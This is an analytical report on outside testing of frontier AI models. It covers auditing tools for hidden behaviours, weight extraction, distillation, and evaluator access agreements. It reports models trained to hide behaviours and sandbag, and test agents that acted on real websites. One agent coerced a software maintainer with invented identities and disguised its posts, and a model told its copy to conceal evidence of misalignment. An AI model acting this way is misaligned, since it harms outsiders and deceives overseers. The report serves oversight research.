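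Anthropic's findings support a weaker claim than Apollo Research's blanket assumption about black-box results. Evaluation awareness was often invisible in the text, and suppressing it sometimes changed behaviour. But most audit turns showed no sign of it, and several tests gave the same result with and without steering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises reading that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

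### When query tools did better

Taylor and colleagues ran a practice game before the main one, using simpler models and giving the blue team no access to activations or fine-tuning. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. The same team did worse in both phases of the main game. The red team had made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging in the practice game, so the result shows that queries can catch sandbagging when it is poorly hidden.

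*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of tools. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions flattered every user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to admit these behaviours.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With every set, it could write system prompts and hold conversations, much as an API customer can. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

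| Tool added to ordinary conversation | What the tool needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many replies written as the user's next turn | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Many prefilled answers | Prefill | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated audits | Messages and system prompts | 30.9% |
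| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to generate many varied inputs and return all the answers. When the agent had to run the same three methods itself, it succeeded 34.5 to 35.0 per cent of the time, no better than with conversation alone. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask for raw-text continuations, it never did. The quality of the search therefore mattered at least as much as the access.

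Changes in format can reveal hidden behaviour. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the models had to write the user's turn themselves, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. So the agent compared how the models treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

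Tools that read activations also helped. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent guessed correctly in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can interpret. Some of those features concerned AI governance and led the agent to ask about policy. But prefilling and raw-text continuation, with a second model generating the inputs, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

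Control over the input format helped this agent more than access to activations did, but customers of closed models don't always have that control. Sheshadri and colleagues call the three winning tools black-box, yet the newest Claude models do not accept prefills, and an interface that puts every request into a chat format doesn't allow raw-text continuation. Conversation alone, at 35.5 per cent, is the closest match to what an ordinary account allows.

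The comparison may also understate the value of access to activations. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model and often failed to interpret what the tools produced. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming problems, which were relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent then asked only generic coding questions. A human specialist might have done better. Steering towards honesty also made some models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

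The way the researchers trained the models also mattered. Half of the 56 models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and raw-text continuation worked especially well on these, probably because it resembled their training. It found the behaviour 86.6 per cent of the time in those that the researchers had trained less strongly against confessing. Tools that used activations raised success on this group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average.

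Sheshadri and colleagues note that in an earlier game, three of four human teams found a model's one hidden objective. Almost every method failed on the hardest models in *AuditBench*. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations instead of documents, and had received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

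## What does wider access put at risk?

Some tests need deeper access, but developers have reasons to withhold it. Someone might steal the model's weights, a rival might train its own model on the model's answers, or a tester or an AI agent might do harm during a test. Each fear has some basis, but most documented incidents came through ordinary accounts or badly controlled test environments.

### Recovering weights from answers

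In 2024, researchers showed that a public API could leak part of a closed model's weights. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used ordinary requests to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models. This layer is a table of weights $W$ that turns the model's last list of activations, $a$, into logits:

$$z = W a$$

The list $a$ is much shorter than the list of logits. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, for instance, $a$ has 8,192 numbers, while there are 32,000 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Every list of 32,000 logits is therefore a mixture of the same 8,192 basic lists. Someone who collects enough of these logit lists can work out how many basic lists there are, which gives the model's width, and then recover $W$ itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

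Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for 4 and 12 dollars. They found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 200 and 800 dollars, but did not extract the final layers, which they estimated would cost about 2,000 and 8,000 dollars. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish them.

In LLaMA 65B, the final layer would contain about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they wrote that directly extending the attack probably could not recover a whole model, because the attack works only on a layer that is a simple multiplication. Charnock and colleagues (2026) still cite the paper when they warn that log-probabilities could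 reveal a model's size.

The attack depended on logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Combining it with log-probabilities made the attack about ten times cheaper. After the researchers reported the problem, Google and then OpenAI limited requests that used both. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

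A version of the attack that used logit bias without log-probabilities also worked, though it needed about 15 times as many queries per logit. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid offering logit bias and log-probabilities together, but a much weaker reason to withdraw log-probabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that letting users freely choose temperature and top-k might leak logits, but left this for future work.

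An earlier restriction probably hindered testers more. In 2023 OpenAI stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that returns the customer's own text. Together, the two settings had let testers score a chosen reply in one request.

The danger is much clearer when outsiders receive the weights themselves. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this as their example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Most of their other examples of theft and leaks involve insiders, customers or contractors, and they acknowledge that their examples do not necessarily come from outside testing.

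### Copying a model by training on its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

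Later claims are larger. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had accused, and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic now attributes 151 million exchanges to one operation by Alibaba. This figure is third-hand, because ClawBeat is a news aggregator summarising another outlet's article.

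Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic describes its evidence, including internet addresses, request records that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and in some cases reports from other companies, but it did not publish the records. The advisory is some corroboration, though the agencies belong to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* (2026).

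Large-scale copying probably took place, given how specific Anthropic's account is. It is less clear how much the copied answers improved the rival models. Anthropic says that distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but it gives no measurement for any of the three companies.

### Does hiding the reasoning stop it?

Hiding log-probabilities has not stopped distillation, because distillers can train on the text alone. Anthropic's API already withheld log-probabilities in March 2025, yet Anthropic reports millions of exchanges by distillers.

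The case for hiding raw reasoning is stronger, because distillers evidently want it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. This text may differ from what the model wrote while solving the problem, so hiding the original probably makes the distilled model worse or more expensive to produce.

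Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent copying. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports a claim by CISA and other agencies that Z.AI used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. Opus 4.8 shows customers at most a summary of its reasoning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had "moved beyond" extracting chains of thought to more elaborate methods, such as generating and cleaning large sets of synthetic data.

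Some copying also bypasses account limits. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations from legitimate customers. The copied model's developer can hardly detect this from its own traffic, because the customers held those conversations themselves.

This evidence does not show that developers should publish raw reasoning. Distillers already work hard to collect imitations of it, and the original would be more useful to them. But a few evaluators with access to raw reasoning would produce far fewer transcripts than these campaigns collected, and the developer would know who they were. Such access would still depend on effective vetting. Anthropic says that people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for students, start-ups and security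 researchers, and it has tightened identity checks on all of these routes.

### When a test looks like copying

Measures against distillation can also affect honest testers. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Automated red-teaming may match all of these patterns. In the earlier temperature example, a test of 1,000 prompts at the fixed setting took 299,000 requests, almost twice as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

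Help Net Security reports that the agencies also advise developers to vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of the model's reasoning, and send requests to a less capable model without telling the customer. A tester wrongly suspected of distillation could then unknowingly publish results for the less capable model, whereas a blocked tester would at least know that the test had failed. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but it doesn't explain how it would treat a legitimate customer whose traffic resembles an attack.

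Developers could avoid this problem by registering testers in advance and exempting their accounts. Testers would then have to trust that their accounts reached the same model as everyone else's.

### Agents that went beyond the test

In the summer of 2026, two outside organisations that test models for developers reported that agents had acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests. These are the best-documented cases of harm or attempted harm during outside testing of closed models.

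AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being careful.

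The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs were not independent, so these figures are not a reliable estimate of how often either model would do this elsewhere. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and it left accounts and files that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions came from one continuous effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

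AISI gives several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not finish the task without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to finish the task. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

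The second organisation, Irregular, had meant to keep its test offline and told the models they had no internet access. A configuration error connected them anyway, and the fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model broke into that site through a basic weakness, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and then operated the site using passwords or keys it had found. Irregular reported this to OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests.

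### Access to the model and access to the internet

Neither incident involved weights, activations, log-probabilities or fine-tuning. The testers had models with reduced safeguards, which is a form of deeper access, but the agents could reach real people and websites only because the test environment was online. On an isolated network, the same agents could have attacked only simulated targets.

The reduced safeguards may still have made a difference, since classifiers might have interrupted some of the attacks. Neither account includes comparison runs with classifiers on. But turning them back on would defeat the purpose of a capability test. Isolating the network interferes less with the test, though agents then can't download tools and may more easily tell that the targets are fake. AISI's later simulations with GPT-6 Astra had this weakness but still revealed attacks on targets outside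 the assignment.

Developers' own tests carry the same risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI links that attack and the two incidents to the same broader problem. Keeping outsiders away from a model therefore doesn't remove the danger if the developer's staff run similar tests on connected machines.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies high-risk tests by outside testers, when it grants their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It also promised to clarify its procedures for reporting incidents and to meet with other developers and government institutes. The announcement contains no new rules. OpenAI still allowed this kind of access afterwards, and AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off.

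AISI announced that it now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, is building finer network controls and live monitoring into its hacking exercises, and checks that agents can complete a task by the intended route. It also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to rate the risk of each kind of access separately. They held three workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, and drew on 39 experts in all. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The table shows part of the result, with a dash where they gave no rating.

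| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
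| Tools and network connections | – | – | – | Medium | – |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. They rate queries among the least risky, even though they rate the risk of queries bypassing safeguards as "high". Ordinary customers can already send queries, so restricting evaluators would do little to reduce that risk.

The matrix is less useful for deciding whether a tester should have log-probabilities or raw reasoning. It places both in the same row as ordinary answers, so a developer can't see how much risk either adds. The ratings are also expert judgements, which the report calls indicative. Google supported the project.

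The matrix also has no column for harm that an agent does to outsiders on its own initiative. Hurel and colleagues analyzed only risks that people cause or make worse. Two months after they published their analysis, agents at AISI used tools and network connections to target strangers, a danger that the last row of the table does not cover.

### What the safeguards protect and what they cost

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical safeguards alongside vetting and contracts, and Charnock and colleagues discuss many of the same safeguards. Cai and colleagues proposed using secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, to certify which model is running.

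| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs the tester | Use with frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access through a special API | Weights, which stay on the developer's servers | The tester can use only the functions the developer provides | In use for raw reasoning and reduced-safeguard models; no white-box pilot by outside evaluators as of January 2026 |
| On-site work | Documents and internals that the developer won't send out | Travel, supervision and limits on the tester's own equipment | Routine in other industries, on which Charnock and colleagues base their case |
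| Secure enclaves | Weights or data while a computer is using them | Slower work and more complicated arrangements | Not yet ready for reliable use at scale |
| Logging | A record of who did what, which helps to trace a leak | The developer may see the tester's prompts and methods | In use; Anthropic traced distillers partly through request records |
| Network controls and live monitoring | People and systems outside the test | Less realistic tests and more preparation | AISI already used network controls in its other evaluations and is adding both to its hacking exercises |

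Remote access prevents a tester from directly copying the weights, which someone did with LLaMA. But the results the server returns can still contain information about the model, as the recovery of OpenAI's final layers showed. A developer that let testers download large numbers of activations would take a greater risk than one that returned only a summary. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments from which nobody can export the weights.

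An enclave could allow deeper work without exposing the weights, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools must first become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Some current systems, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time. Cai and colleagues measured only a small loss of speed, but they tested ordinary answers, not gradients or large sets of activations.

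Logs help developers investigate misuse afterward, but someone has to read them in time to prevent misuse. They also let the developer read every prompt a tester writes, and the developer could train the model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The tester and developer could agree that only security staff may read the logs, or that the developer may open them only after an alert.

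Simpler measures address more ordinary dangers. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, and permissions limited to the task, because stolen or forgotten credentials increase every other risk. These measures are a small burden on testers, although a tester who finds something unexpected near the end of a project may need longer access to pursue it.

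All of these arrangements take up the developer's staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate obstacle. They suggest appointing one person to handle each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They think the benefits may outweigh the burden, partly because companies already invite outside testers when no law requires it. But companies made that choice while access was mostly limited to queries, so it is weak evidence that they would accept the burden of letting outsiders examine a model's internals.

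## Who decides what may be tested, and on what terms?

A tester with an ordinary account has accepted the developer's terms of service, which often forbid the testing they want to do. An invited tester has permission and usually better access, but has to sign an agreement that may limit what they can examine and publish. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began arranging for invited testers to work inside their companies, but on very different terms.

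### Testing without an invitation

According to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*, customers of that intermediary must get its approval before attempting jailbreaks or prompt injections, because most of the models' terms of service do not support red-teaming.

To get OpenRouter's approval for adversarial testing, an applicant has to describe the research, name the models and the companies that serve them, list the types of attack and give a timetable. OpenRouter generally decides within five business days and can refuse. Customers who test without approval risk losing access to particular models, being banned by the company that serves the model, or being banned from the whole platform. "Zero data retention", which stops companies from storing a customer's prompts, does not hide a test, because some classifiers can flag a prompt while it is in the computer's memory, without storing it.

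Approval can also change what the test measures. OpenRouter uses approval to coordinate with the companies that serve the models, so that they don't flag the tester's account. This helps someone who is studying the model itself. But developers also monitor accounts. OpenAI, for example, temporarily checks every request from a customer who has sent many risky ones. A tester with an exempt account can't find out how long a real attacker would go unnoticed by the developer.

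Testers who go ahead without approval have a reason to send as few requests as possible. Suppose that each harmful request carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the account. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs 299 requests for one prompt, or 2,990 for ten prompts. The chances that the account survives are

$$0.999^{299} \approx 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.999^{2990} \approx 0.05$$

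So the tester will probably finish one prompt but almost certainly not ten. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but any risk that grows with the number of requests will discourage testers from the long runs they need to find rare failures.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given period, have a similar effect. The earlier example of 1,000 prompts at a fixed temperature took 299,000 requests. At 50 requests a minute and one cent per answer, that would take just over four days and cost 2,990 dollars, which most funded researchers could manage. Long agent tasks are much more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's simulated company network used 73.1 million tokens. At an assumed average price of 5 dollars per million tokens, one such run would cost about 366 dollars, and 299 runs would cost about 109,000 dollars.

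Developers can make outside testing affordable by paying for the computing. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. Its list of published evaluations suggests how much the testing of closed models depends on such help. Of the 15 reports on the list, dated from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 came from partnerships with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download, and one of them also covered Qwen models. METR says it occasionally tests released models without the developer's involvement, but the list includes no closed model tested that way.

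### How long invited testers get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as a sign that evaluators have adequate time. The table compares some recent arrangements with that figure. The time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, and the others come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the magazine Mother Jones, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

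| Work | Time | Approximate business days |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | One week | 5 |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2026 | 16 February to 16 March | 21, for four companies |
| Investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack, summer 2026 | Two days on site, later extended to six | 6 |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from early December 2026 | Six weeks | 30, before holidays |
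| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months | 85 |

The code's figure is for evaluating a model, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to reconstruct an incident and Apollo has to examine several stages of a model's development. Still, a week is very short. The auditors in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours and misjudged three of their five models, and three people working a 40-hour week have half that time.

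In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had too much material for the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident.

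The timing of a test also matters, because testing only the final version leaves testers little time to investigate surprising results and the developer little time to fix them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In one exception, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

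### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it much more access and information than a customer gets. METR had API access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk report. The list of what OpenAI supplied does not include weights, activations or fine-tuning.

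In return, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public.

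But the understanding was informal, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It considers such reviews a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, and calls the evaluation an excellent step forward.

The warning matters because METR's main conclusion did not rest on its own measurement alone. Its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark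 scores that OpenAI had shared. METR did not produce those scores, though they may well be accurate.

METR also drew on reports of the model's misconduct inside OpenAI, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. It found the openness of this behaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI notices overt misconduct and tells outsiders about it, the company would probably notice more worrying tendencies too. This inference seems fairly weak, because a monitor that catches careless deception may still miss careful deception. METR partly concedes this, saying it would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional test before release can't settle the question, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

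At least one outside evaluation has relied on what the developer says. METR's November 2025 risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed several key assumptions alongside assertions from OpenAI. One was that the model had not undergone training that would give it an incentive to hide relevant information. An evaluator who only has an API can look for signs that such an assertion is false, but can't inspect the training.

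### From API tests to evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators.

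Apollo Research argues for this kind of embedded evaluation by citing the Hugging Face attack. The incident arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. This is a good argument against relying on final tests, but it does not show that embedded evaluators would have noticed the incident in time. Some risks also depend on things no model interface reveals, such as whether the company monitors every copy of a model that its staff use.

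GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear way to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect the company's decisions.

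### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of OpenAI's description of each project.

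| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
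| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and safety documents | OpenAI approves the team; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

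Apollo's project is the longest of those with a stated duration. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check which reason applies in a given case, so Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work in public is very important.

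Information from employees is harder for Apollo to use. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also keep a true statement unpublished when the only evidence for it is a person's word.

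Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for the computing, equipment and workspace but gives Transluce no money. Transluce can request more access during the work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

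The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most important of Transluce's terms. At least one of the models it will examine is available only inside OpenAI. If Transluce found that model to be badly deceptive, it could tell the committee, which gets an unredacted report, but not the public. Yet one of the main arguments for embedded evaluation is that dangerous behaviour can appear in a model long before anyone outside the company can use it.

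Goodfire's project looks more like technical help for OpenAI than an audit. Its researchers will help find problems in training runs, and OpenAI's staff will use the findings to make improvements. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. The project may greatly improve safety, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI's claims.

### Is this employee-like access?

The agreements do not meet Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's project descriptions, which mention researchers who can provide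 context for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR.

Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. An employee with a complaint about the company would have good reason not to start one. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

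Some of the sharpest criticism comes from three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately in a collaboration with outsiders, and worries that this will make other employees reluctant to speak to assessors. The former employees are in dispute with the company, and Mother Jones, which also criticises the agreements, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. However, the published terms independently support the former employees' central point.

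METR's October proposal gives a more specific standard. METR wants to carry out three investigations at each developer: study internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, test whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Its experimenters would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

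OpenAI has agreed to part of the first investigation. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The planned study of monitoring would cover some of the second investigation if the two sides agree on its scope. Neither of the two assessments OpenAI describes includes the third investigation. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

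A project's scope can also shrink after the announcement. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training", and researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so its report needs confirmation. If the report is right, Apollo would struggle to assess claims about training, testing and internal use from so little of the evidence.

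The agreements still improve on what testers had before. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it could query the model and read its reasoning, but OpenAI chose which internal incidents to report. METR can now search the transcripts and monitoring records of a training run for failures that OpenAI missed.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's terms give METR access much closer to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

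Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which again cites TechCrunch. OpenAI, by contrast, requires assessors to use approved contacts.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
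|---|---|---|
| Lowest, which includes SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge in public |
| Highest, METR only | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. Readers therefore learn very little from an announcement that a company has "independent evaluators" unless they know what access and publication rights those evaluators have.

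METR had to negotiate its publication rights. Reuters reported shortly before the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions.

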